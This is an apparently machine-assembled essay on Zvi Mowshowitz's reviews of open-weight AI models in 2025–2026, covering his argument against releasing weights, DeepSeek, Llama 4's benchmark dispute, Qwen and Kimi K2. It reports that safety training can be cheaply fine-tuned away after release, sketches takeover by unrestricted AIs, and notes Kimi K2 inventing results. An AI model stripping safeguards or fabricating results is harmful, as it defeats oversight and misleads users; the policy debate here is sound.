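# Zvi Mowshowitz on Open-Weight AI Models in 2025

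## Open weights and Mowshowitz's case against releasing them, up to DeepSeek r1

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) with a weekly news roundup and long reviews of new models. Many of the models he reviewed in 2025 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, whereas customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Early in the year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a small fraction of their price. Mowshowitz praised r1 and used it for much of his own work. He also argued, as he had since at least 2023, that releasing open-weight models becomes dangerous once they are capable enough, and that no safeguard can change that.

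### How he reviews a model

By August 2026 he was publishing five or more long posts a week, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the notes to a podcast interview with him. In his reviews, he usually starts by reading the developer's paper and going through its benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. He also looks for tests built by outsiders, because developers are not trying to score well on those. Then he quotes users, often dozens and mostly from social media, and comments as he goes.

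In *DeepSeek v3*, his review of 31 December 2024, Mowshowitz wrote that benchmarks are "good negative selection", meaning that they can show that a model is poor but not that it is great. DeepSeek's published scores put its v3 model alongside Claude Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. The review also included outside tests, and v3 came 22nd on one of them, AidanBench, a private test of whether a model can give varied answers that still make sense.

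Users' reports are weaker evidence. Mowshowitz filters them as little as he can, which guards against cherry-picking, but they come from self-selected enthusiasts who try a model in its first days on whatever task they have at hand. Such reports can't establish an error rate, and they reveal almost nothing about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Mowshowitz's speed also leads to mistakes. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, his review of January 2025, he put r1's price advantage over OpenAI's o1 at about tenfold rather than thirtyfold for people who want only the final answer, because DeepSeek also charges for the model's reasoning text. A reader pointed out that OpenAI charges for o1's hidden reasoning too, so thirtyfold was right.

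### Weights, experts and reasoning

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Publishing the weights is loosely called "open source". Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild the program, whereas a company that releases weights usually withholds its training data and training code. Mowshowitz observed in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* in July 2024 that Meta called its Llama models open source but guarded many of its methods.

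Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to add a skill or remove a habit such as refusing dangerous requests. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which cheaply passes on some of the stronger model's ability. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the leading example at the end of 2024.

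*DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* explains that in a mixture of experts, a gating module picks which groups of parameters process each piece of input and leaves the rest idle. Describing the size of such a model therefore takes two numbers. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active at any moment. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines the cost of each answer.

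### The case against release

The r1 review contains a section headed "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", and it is the fullest statement of his position. Together with his 2024 post on Llama, it gives an argument with these premises:

1. A release is permanent. The developer cannot recall the copies.
2. Safeguards do not survive release. Anyone can cheaply train them away, which leaves a model that obeys only its user.
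3. Nobody can prevent later improvements, so a release also hands over whatever others can make of the model afterwards.
4. Someone will put the model to the worst available use, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to telling it to take over the world for fun. Nobody can stop them short of monitoring every computer.
5. Defenders with better AI can contain this only if they have a lead, use it and keep it indefinitely, and only if defence is not much harder than attack.
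6. Even without malice, competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to unrestricted AIs, until humans no longer control the outcome.
7. So far the models have been too weak to do the worst of this. Above some level of capability that protection disappears, and release does more harm than good.

The second premise had quantitative support by 2024, when Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade reported that his team could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for fifty cents. For the third, Mowshowitz used DeepSeek itself. He asked Anthropic's Claude to estimate the computing cost of turning v3 into the reasoning model r1, and accepted its answer of perhaps $2 million to $3 million. He argued that from then on, publishing a base model amounted to publishing its reasoning version. The estimate is uncertain, but his inference has held up well. In February 2025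 a public set of a thousand reasoning traces appeared, and fine-tuning on it could turn even Llama 3.1 405B, released the previous July, into a reasoning model at very low cost.

Mowshowitz also worries that open weights benefit rival states, but he develops this concern less. He expected the largest effect of Llama 3.1 405B to be helping America's rivals. In his r1 review, he mentions "massive geopolitical implications" but doesn't elaborate.

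The case depends on the seventh premise, and Mowshowitz is more permissive on that premise than in his heading. He had "zero problem" with Meta's release of Llama 3.1 70B. He was also fine with the far larger 405B, which he thought was more than 99% likely to be safe enough, but he objected to the precedent because Zuckerberg was promising to keep releasing whatever came next. He told readers not to panic about r1. By the summer of 2026 the heading had become "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", and Mowshowitz conceded in *AI #179 Part 2* that the danger threshold "has proven higher than I expected". He still expected open models to match Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, within about a year.

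### The replies

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a manifesto alongside Llama 3.1. He argued, in a passage reproduced in LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that openness spreads the benefits of AI and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander made a sharper argument about ownership in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argued that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, and that if AI becomes central to life, owning a model could separate free people from "corporate serfs".

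Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He lists privacy, cost and freedom of action among the reasons to use an open model. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if power is concentrated, a small group makes the decisions, while if it is dispersed, nobody does and competition puts machines in control of civilization. Both prospects terrify him. He thinks most people reject the danger they understand and overlook the other. He may be right, but he has no arrangement that avoids both dangers and instead suggests going slower.

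Zuckerberg argued that open weights are safer by comparing them to Linux, an open operating system that grows more secure because many people inspect it. Mowshowitz answered that a flaw in Linux mostly hurts whoever runs it and its developers can fix it afterwards, whereas someone running a dangerous AI can hurt everybody else and no one can patch the copies. He gave much the same answer in 2026, when a large part of the technology industry signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

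Zuckerberg argued that wide access would help defenders more than attackers, citing Meta, which protects its social networks by running AI at a scale its attackers cannot match. Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from this example, since Meta wins by having better tools than the attackers, and equal access would remove that advantage. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that a virus can spread in days while a treatment can take years to deploy. None of them measured the balance, and it probably differs between hacking and biology. Zuckerberg also expected China to steal closed models anyway. Mowshowitz agreed that the laboratories' security was terrible and concluded that they should fix it. He added that anyone who really believed secrets could not be kept should want to stop dangerous models from being built.

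The most careful reply concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, urged the US government to judge open models by how much they increase risk over closed models and search engines. Mowshowitz reached a similar view of that year's models, since he thought spammers and phishers would hardly bother with the 405B model when cheaper ones did the job. He disagrees with supporters of the marginal-risk test about timing. The test requires evidence of added harm before anyone restricts a release, and if releases are permanent, that evidence can arrive too late to use. The test also has to be run on the version of the model that attackers would use. Meta reported that Llama 3 gave insignificant help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and Mowshowitz replied that this meant little unless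 the testers had a version without safeguards, since attackers would have one.

Researchers want weights so they can study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Bommasani, Nrusimha and colleagues, writing in March 2026, describe such benefits alongside the risks of arbitrary modification, use without oversight and irreversible spread. Their co-authors include people from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and from the Center for AI Safety, so the first two premises seem to be common ground. Mowshowitz answers that developers can give researchers full access without putting the weights online, provided they avoid Meta's mistake with the first Llama, whose weights leaked after Meta sent out download links.

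Mowshowitz's heading "Nothing can fix this" is more contentious. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper describes his work at MIT on safeguards that go deeper into a model and are harder to remove. He thinks developers can partly reduce the risks, though today's defences are weak. Mowshowitz's text says that no *known* technique survives release, which is more compatible with Casper's research than the heading is.

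Some writers accept Mowshowitz's facts but reject his conclusion. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. But it also credits them with speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI, both of which could lower the far larger risk of an AI takeover. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* proposes keeping open models a year or two behind the best closed ones, with a disclosure period before release if they catch up, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers. Mowshowitz is closer to these compromises than his slogan suggests. He wrote in 2024 that the central argument is over whether open models should have an upper bound on capability or meet ordinary safety rules, and that almost nobody wants a world without open models.

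### DeepSeek v3 and the six-million-dollar figure

DeepSeek published v3 at the end of December 2024. The company reported 2,788,000 hours of training on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5,576,000 at $2 an hour. Willison calculated that Meta had used eleven times as many hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. Mowshowitz thought the dollar figure was fair as long as people remembered that it covered only computing. He judged v3 the best open model and the best at its price, plausibly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o but not as good as Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek charged $0.28 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $15 for Sonnet.

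Mowshowitz took the release seriously because it showed that DeepSeek could solve hard engineering problems, and because a model with few active parameters had done better than he had thought possible. He concluded that American limits on chip exports were worth strengthening, since a shortage of chips had plainly held DeepSeek back. Many readers instead saw the release as proof that the limits had failed.

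### r1 and the panic

DeepSeek built r1 on v3 using a simple method. For a first version, r1-Zero, the company gave the model problems and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without grading its reasoning. The model learned by itself to think longer and to go back over its first attempts. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for r1 DeepSeek added a small set of worked examples and further rounds of training. It then distilled r1 into six smaller models.

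Mowshowitz rated r1 a notch below o1. He most liked that users could read r1's chain of thought, whereas OpenAI hid o1's. "Read the chain of thought. Leave the output," he advised, because he could use the model's reasoning to judge how far to trust an answer and how to ask better questions. The thinking struck him as very human and nothing special, which he took as tentative evidence that the method might not scale far on computing power alone.

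Investors reacted several days after the release. Aspan (2025) reported in *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* that on 27 January 2025 DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart and American stocks tumbled. Nvidia was down 11% and the Nasdaq index 2.5% when Mowshowitz wrote *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*. The investor Marc Andreessen called r1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase that 404 Media repeated in *DeepSeek Mania Shakes AI Industry to Its Core*.

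Mowshowitz thought people were reacting to the wrong thing. He had written in his r1 review that the main news was v3. According to Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, v3 had drawn less attention because the field had already moved on to reasoning models, but the cheap base model was the real achievement and adding reasoning was a modest extra expense. The number that alarmed investors was the computing bill for v3, which had been public for a month. Mowshowitz complained in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* that commentators mistook it for the full cost of creating r1. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put DeepSeek's spending on hardware over its history well above $500 million.

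He also rejected the claim that China had "roughly caught up", though he agreed that America's lead over China and closed models' lead over open ones were smaller than he had believed. When OpenAI accused DeepSeek of violating its terms of service by distilling o1, he found the complaint very funny and wrote in *DeepSeek Don't Panic* that he saw nothing OpenAI could do about it.

### What he wanted done about it

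Near the end of his r1 review, Mowshowitz turned to policy and survival. He thought r1 meaningfully raised the risk of a catastrophe from misuse, but guessed that society would muddle through, partly because OpenAI's stronger o3 models would soon be available for defense. He was more worried about where development was heading. DeepSeek's stated mission was to build and release artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and he doubted that China's government understood what the company was doing. He was also bothered that DeepSeek had trained r1 to be helpful and harmless but not, as far as he could see, honest, and he saw no natural place for a human in a loop where models improve by grading themselves. He wrote that this path seemed to make it more likely that everyone dies soon. Earlier in the review, considering only r1's way of reasoning, he had found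 the net effect unclear.

Still, his recommendations hardly changed, and he told readers to find that suspicious. He argued that r1 made the problem more urgent without changing where it led, and that he knew of no better options. The measures were designed to do minimal harm and were about as much as society could manage at that stage. He wrote that the news was a reason to do more, but that realistically nobody could, especially under the new administration, until the evidence became clearer to people in power. His first recommendation was transparency about the largest training runs, because President Trump had just repealed the executive order that required companies to report them. He also wanted better security at the laboratories, cooperation with the American and British AI safety institutes, and groundwork for an agreement with China, which he had urged after v3 under the slogan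 "Pick Up the Phone". He asked for much more work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, including methods that might work with openness. He called any strategy fragile if it relied on a lasting American lead or on closed models staying ahead of open ones.

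## Llama 4 and the dispute over its benchmark scores, from April 2025

Meta released Llama 4 less than three months after DeepSeek released r1. In January, in remarks Willison quoted, Zuckerberg had said that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive and Llama 4 to lead. But the release hurt Meta's reputation, because its most impressive score belonged to a version of the model that nobody could download. Mowshowitz decided that he could no longer trust what Meta said about its models. Later disclosures support that decision, but the evidence for his low opinion of the models is more mixed.

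### The Saturday release

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday, 5 April 2025, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025), Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, and both use 17 billion at a time. Behemoth had nearly two trillion and used 288 billion at a time. All three are mixture-of-experts models, and Mowshowitz presumed that Meta had copied the design from DeepSeek's v3 and r1.

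Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and matched the latest DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding. It advertised a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 10 million tokens for Scout. It also claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics tests.

Meta launched Llama 4 on a Saturday, which big companies almost never do with a major product. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), an issue of a newsletter on open models, pointed to a change in Meta's public code suggesting that the company had planned to launch the following Monday. Zuckerberg said only that Saturday was when it was ready, which Mowshowitz did not consider an explanation.

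In his review a few days later, Mowshowitz called the models deeply disappointing and said the public reaction was the most negative he had seen to any release. He had seen equally misleading releases only from non-American labs whose numbers he already discounted. He now put Meta in that category and wrote that, until it showed otherwise, it did not belong with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

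### How an unreleased model came second on Arena

Meta's best evidence was a score of 1417 on Arena, the leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each AI model i has a strength π_i and beats model j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

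Before the launch, Meta tuned a version of Maverick for chatting and entered it on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". It wrote long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons, and voters liked them enough to rank it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta quoted the score in its announcement, attributing it to "an experimental chat version", but released a different Maverick for download. The attribution was accurate but easy to miss. On launch day, Willison (2025) reported the second-place ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and then had to add a correction.

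LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the match-ups. Mowshowitz read some of the winning answers and wrote that they made him want to puke. LMArena also tightened its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. Meta had not broken the rules in place at the time, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*.

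LMArena then tested the version people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd by 12 April. The drop looks worse than it was because neighbouring models often have very close scores. Arena's rankings had other oddities, such as placing the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A few weeks later Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He said the released version ranked lower because it lacked that tuning. His warning about leaderboards is sound, but his account also confirms that Meta had promoted Llama 4 with a score that the released model could not reach.

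### Tuning, contamination and cheating

Mowshowitz distinguished between three accusations that critics made against Meta. He had little doubt that Meta had tuned for Arena or something very like it. He called this a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged the experimental variants and said the company often tests different configurations.

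Contamination, a separate problem, occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. These questions circulate online, so a developer that trains on much of the internet will pick some up by accident unless it works to keep them out. Mowshowitz reproduced a result that, in his words, "sure looks like cheating", but he noted that with more than 22 trillion tokens of training data, carelessness alone could explain it. He was less doubtful than he once would have been that Meta would let this happen.

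The most serious accusation was that Meta had deliberately trained on test sets. An anonymous post made the claim, and Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduced it. The poster claimed to have resigned over the practice and mentioned a rumour that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Interconnects noted that Meta's head of AI research had left days before the launch but thought this was probably unrelated. Mowshowitz assumed the accusation was false because he didn't think Meta would go that far or would have needed to.

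Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that the claim of training on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that", VentureBeat reported. He blamed the uneven results on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. Willison's experience gives this some support, since Scout produced endless looping text for him through one service and a coherent but short answer through another. But faulty hosting can't explain the Arena score, and Al-Dahle's denial doesn't rule out accidental contamination.

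In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, the published scores did not all come from one model, and Meta had treated other tests roughly as it treated Arena. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and may have held a grudge, but his account is consistent with what LMArena and Zuckerberg had already said. It does not show that anyone trained on test questions, which was the worst accusation, so Mowshowitz seems to have been right to doubt that accusation and to withdraw his trust.

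### The Leaderboard Illusion

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's own practices encouraged this behaviour. They combined several sets of records covering two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, and collected random battles from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under false names. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4, or 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. Google had ten. Companies could test as many variants as they liked and publish only the score they chose.

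Every Arena score is an estimate with some random error, so if a company tests N variants and reports the best, the expected value of max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N) is higher than the expected value of any single score β̂_k, even when all the variants are equally good. To show this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

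The study also found that companies receive unequal amounts of data from Arena's visitors. Google got an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test the effect of this data, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures. With no Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over using none. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where scores fell slightly.

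LMArena disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and several of its objections are good:

- **Private testing.** The study's simulation depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ. The paper itself puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.
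- **Identical copies.** The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so the difference could be chance.
- **The 112% gain.** An AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not measure human votes on Arena.
- **Open models.** LMArena put their share at 40.9% and accused the study of reporting 8.8%. This objection is weaker. The study counts open-weight models and fully open-source models separately, and its two figures add up to 38.6%.

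Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper. Still, Willison thought LMArena's first replies missed the main point, that companies gain by entering dozens of variants and hiding the scores of the weaker ones.

The Maverick affair suggests he was right, even if LMArena's estimate of 11 points is correct. A gain that small could hardly lift a model from 32nd place to second. Luck probably mattered much less than the chance to learn what voters like and build a model around it. LMArena said it was good for providers to find their best models this way. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not agree to publish the scores of variants that companies never released.

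### How good the released models were

Mowshowitz gathered every outside test he could find. The table gives the main results. The Fiction.live and Artificial Analysis figures come from The Decoder, and the Aider figure from *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Epoch AI is also the source for the last column, which covers a closed OpenAI model released nine days after Llama 4.

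| Test | What it measures | Scout | Maverick | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 0.5% | 4.38% | OpenAI model: 4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A harder set of such puzzles | 0% | 0% | OpenAI model: 0% |
| LiveBench | A regularly updated mix of tasks | – | 54.38 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: slightly higher |
| Aider polyglot | Editing code in several languages | – | 16% | OpenAI model: 32% |
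| Fiction.live | Understanding a story of 120,000 tokens | 15.6% | 28.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 90.6% |
| Artificial Analysis index | A combination of seven tests | 43 | 50 | DeepSeek v3 (March version): higher |

The Fiction.live result is the most damaging, because Meta had made long context a selling point and Scout failed at about a hundredth of its advertised length. The ARC-AGI scores look terrible but mean less, since the OpenAI model did no better. Scoring methods also matter, as Scout gained seven points on the Artificial Analysis index when the testers began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

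Some people liked Maverick. Mowshowitz quoted the user xjdr, who considered it a specialized model, good at agentic work and at calling tools (operating other software through structured requests). Mowshowitz allowed that it might find such a niche but objected that Meta had presented it as good at everything. Interconnects called the released model "quite smart" and blamed the chatty Arena version for its bad reputation. A commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter also found Maverick "oddly smart" and suspected that Meta had spoiled a good base model in the later stages of training.

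Epoch AI's combined index ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release, level with DeepSeek-V3, which Mowshowitz had praised in December. By late 2026, Maverick had fallen to 160th of 248. Mowshowitz's remark that the models did not "seem to be any good" was therefore too harsh on Maverick, though fair given Meta's claims and resources.

### An estimate from computing power

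A reader replying to the review argued that Maverick's weakness should have surprised nobody. The argument uses a standard rule of thumb. For each token of training data, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction and about four more to learn from the error. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens:

- Maverick: 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations
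- Behemoth: 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The reader put the training compute of GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than a hundred times Maverick's total. Even Behemoth had used only about 35% more than the previous year's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had reported using 32,000 chips for Behemoth, and the reader inferred that it had cancelled a promised run on 100,000. The reader considered that cancellation the real news, since a strong Maverick would have been an engineering feat worthy of DeepSeek or Anthropic, and Meta had not achieved one.

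This accounts well for how far Maverick trails the best closed models, if the guesses about those models are right. It is less useful for comparing models of similar size. By the reader's estimate, DeepSeek-V3 used only about twice as much compute as Maverick. Scout, which Meta trained on about 40 trillion tokens, comes out at 4.1 × 10²⁴, nearly twice Maverick's figure, but is the weaker model. Meta also trained Maverick partly on the outputs of the larger Behemoth, and the formula leaves out what it learned from them.

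Willison quoted the machine-learning writer Andriy Burkov, who concluded more broadly that making models bigger no longer helps without training in reasoning. Mowshowitz thought that size still helped but could not make up for a company's poor execution.

### The licence

Llama 4's licence restricted large companies' use of the weights, required anyone who built on them to put "Llama" in the new model's name, and required users to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Mowshowitz wrote that European companies got no licence, while Interconnects described a narrower ban on using the vision features in the European Union.

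Mowshowitz objected that Chinese companies and the Chinese government would ignore such terms, while American companies would have to comply or choose another model, so the licence handicapped the people Meta might have wanted to help. "Be open, or be closed," he wrote. He added that this would have mattered more if the models had been good. He also did not think the licence offered any protection against misuse. He presumed that the main safeguard was that Scout and Maverick were too weak to cause new trouble.

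Others disliked the licence for commercial reasons. DeepSeek had released its latest flagship under the nearly unconditional MIT licence, and Willison thought Meta's "janky" terms could now drive developers elsewhere. The models' size was another obstacle. Even compressed, Scout did not fit on a consumer graphics card, so most of the hobbyists who had built a community around earlier Llamas could not run it. Mowshowitz thought Google, with its smaller Gemma 3, had become America's leader in open models.

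### Behemoth and Meta's return to open weights

Meta never released Behemoth. It abandoned the model because of poor performance, according to Lockwood. LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" about Llama 4 and lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta reorganized its AI work under Alexandr Wang, and on 8 April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights, as AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops* (2026) reported. When version 1.1 followed in July, Fortune (2026) noted that Meta did not say how the model compared with the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz had also complained about selective comparisons in Llama 4's launch.

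Meta's short closed period ended on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Willison ran it on his own computer and thought its size suited any machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Glimmer therefore addressed the two main complaints about Llama 4, its licence terms and its size. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, attributed the change to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses that wanted control of their models.

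A much larger release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that can run on two linked Mac Studio computers. Its licence again has commercial terms, though Meta says many developers can use it for free. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and said the model met the thresholds of the company's own risk framework. By Mowshowitz's argument, such training offers little protection after release.

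## How Mowshowitz judged Qwen, Kimi and later DeepSeek models, from April 2025

After Llama 4, the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies. Mowshowitz judged most of them good for the price, but not as good as their benchmark scores suggested. He based this partly on how few people told him they were using the models. Later measurements support discounting the scores somewhat, but he badly underrated Qwen, and by 2026 he was giving benchmarks more weight.

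### Qwen 3 and the four trusted labs

Alibaba released Qwen 3 at the end of April 2025, a little over three weeks after Llama 4. The family has eight models, ranging from one with 0.6 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active. Alibaba published very high scores for them.

Mowshowitz gave the release one paragraph in his weekly roundup. He had seen only one account of real use, from a user called Hasan Can, who was disappointed. Mowshowitz wrote that firms like Alibaba often publish impressive scores for models that nobody then uses. He repeated that, except for four top labs he did not name, he trusted a lab's benchmarks only to rule models out.

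One disappointed user is almost no evidence, and people did use Qwen 3. Nathan Lambert declared in *Qwen 3* (2025), published in his newsletter Interconnects, that "the default is Qwen" and that Alibaba had dethroned Llama. He liked the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and the range of sizes, including small models of the kind Llama 4 lacked, and expected to use the models in his own research very soon. By July, Willison thought it undeniable that the best open-weight models came from Chinese labs, as he wrote in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* (2025), and he had run Qwen's 30-billion-parameter models on his laptop. In November, Lambert wrote in *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* that Qwen had once been known for "benchmaxing", or tuning models to do well on tests, but that its models were now "legitimately fantastic".

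Lambert shared some of Mowshowitz's suspicion. All of Qwen 3's scores came from its reasoning mode, probably with the token limit at its maximum. Alibaba had also distilled the smaller models from the larger ones, which Lambert thought would probably raise scores more than general reliability. In his limited trials, the models were slightly less robust than the best ones. These were good reasons to discount the scores, but not to predict that nobody would want the models. Researchers and hobbyists often need a model they can alter or run on their own machine, and it doesn't have to be the best. Mowshowitz mostly asks which model gives him the best answers, so he is poorly placed to notice these users.

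### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with about 200 employees, released Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model, in July 2025. It extended DeepSeek's design, with a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active. Output cost $2.50 per million tokens.

K2's main technical novelty was its optimizer, the procedure for adjusting the weights at each step of training. Most developers used AdamW, which scales the adjustment for each weight separately. Moonshot used a version of Muon, which works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Any proposed adjustment to the matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ give the directions of change and Σ gives the strength of each. Muon applies approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes them equally strong, so that a few strong ones don't dominate.

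Muon had worked well on small models, but some people expected it to become unstable on large ones. Moonshot's researchers added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjusted the size of the updates. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike, a sudden jump in error that can spoil a run. By the rule of thumb used in the argument over Llama 4, training took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, only a third more than Maverick's training.

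In *Kimi K2*, his review that month, Mowshowitz called the model plausibly the best for creative writing. It ranked first on a creative-writing benchmark, the emotional-intelligence test EQ-Bench 3 and a short-story test by the independent tester Lech Mazur. Users liked its large vocabulary and its use of specific names and places. Mazur, however, found the stories skilful but overloaded with metaphor, with characters who mainly served the theme.

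Mowshowitz suspected that some of K2's appeal was novelty. He argued that readers take a while to notice any writer's habits, and that American models have such similar habits that people tire of them all at the same time. He thought K2 was probably better as well as different, but he had not yet used it himself.

K2 did badly on Mazur's test of hallucination (making things up) and "downright terribly" on an elimination game that tests social skills. Some users also caught it inventing results. Still, Mowshowitz noted that he was not seeing the complaints one commentator had predicted, although outside benchmarks clearly showed the weaknesses.

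He also tried to explain why a small Chinese company had built such a model when dozens of Western companies could have. In China, a cheap and open model brings national prestige, and the government and the industry encourage it. An American team with the same skills can get a higher valuation or better salaries by doing something else, and a top lab could overtake its model at any time. Profit margins on serving an open model are also usually close to zero. This explains the absence of American start-ups fairly well, but it applies less to large companies that can afford to give a model away. By the end of 2026, the leading American open-weight model came from one of them, Amazon.

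### DeepSeek v3.1 and v3.2

DeepSeek released v3.1 in August 2025. It combined a reasoning mode and a direct mode in one model. DeepSeek claimed a score of 66 on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Artificial Analysis scored v3.1 at 60 and r1 at 59. In *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had tried to poll his Twitter followers about the model, but well over 90% of respondents clicked "see results", which left too few answers to use.

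Mowshowitz concluded that DeepSeek v3.1 was a small upgrade, because people would have been shouting about a model that was really that good at coding. He was probably right about its peak ability. But Teortaxes, a commentator and DeepSeek enthusiast, pointed out that v3.1 needed at most half as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor. That is a real improvement for anyone paying by the token, though headline scores don't measure it.

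Mowshowitz partly excused DeepSeek because, he wrote, it had been forced to do much of the year's training on Huawei chips. Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu of the Financial Times had reported that Chinese authorities encouraged the company to use Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems training its next reasoning model, which delayed a launch planned for May. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The report therefore supports a narrower claim than Mowshowitz's, that DeepSeek lost months trying to train on Huawei chips.

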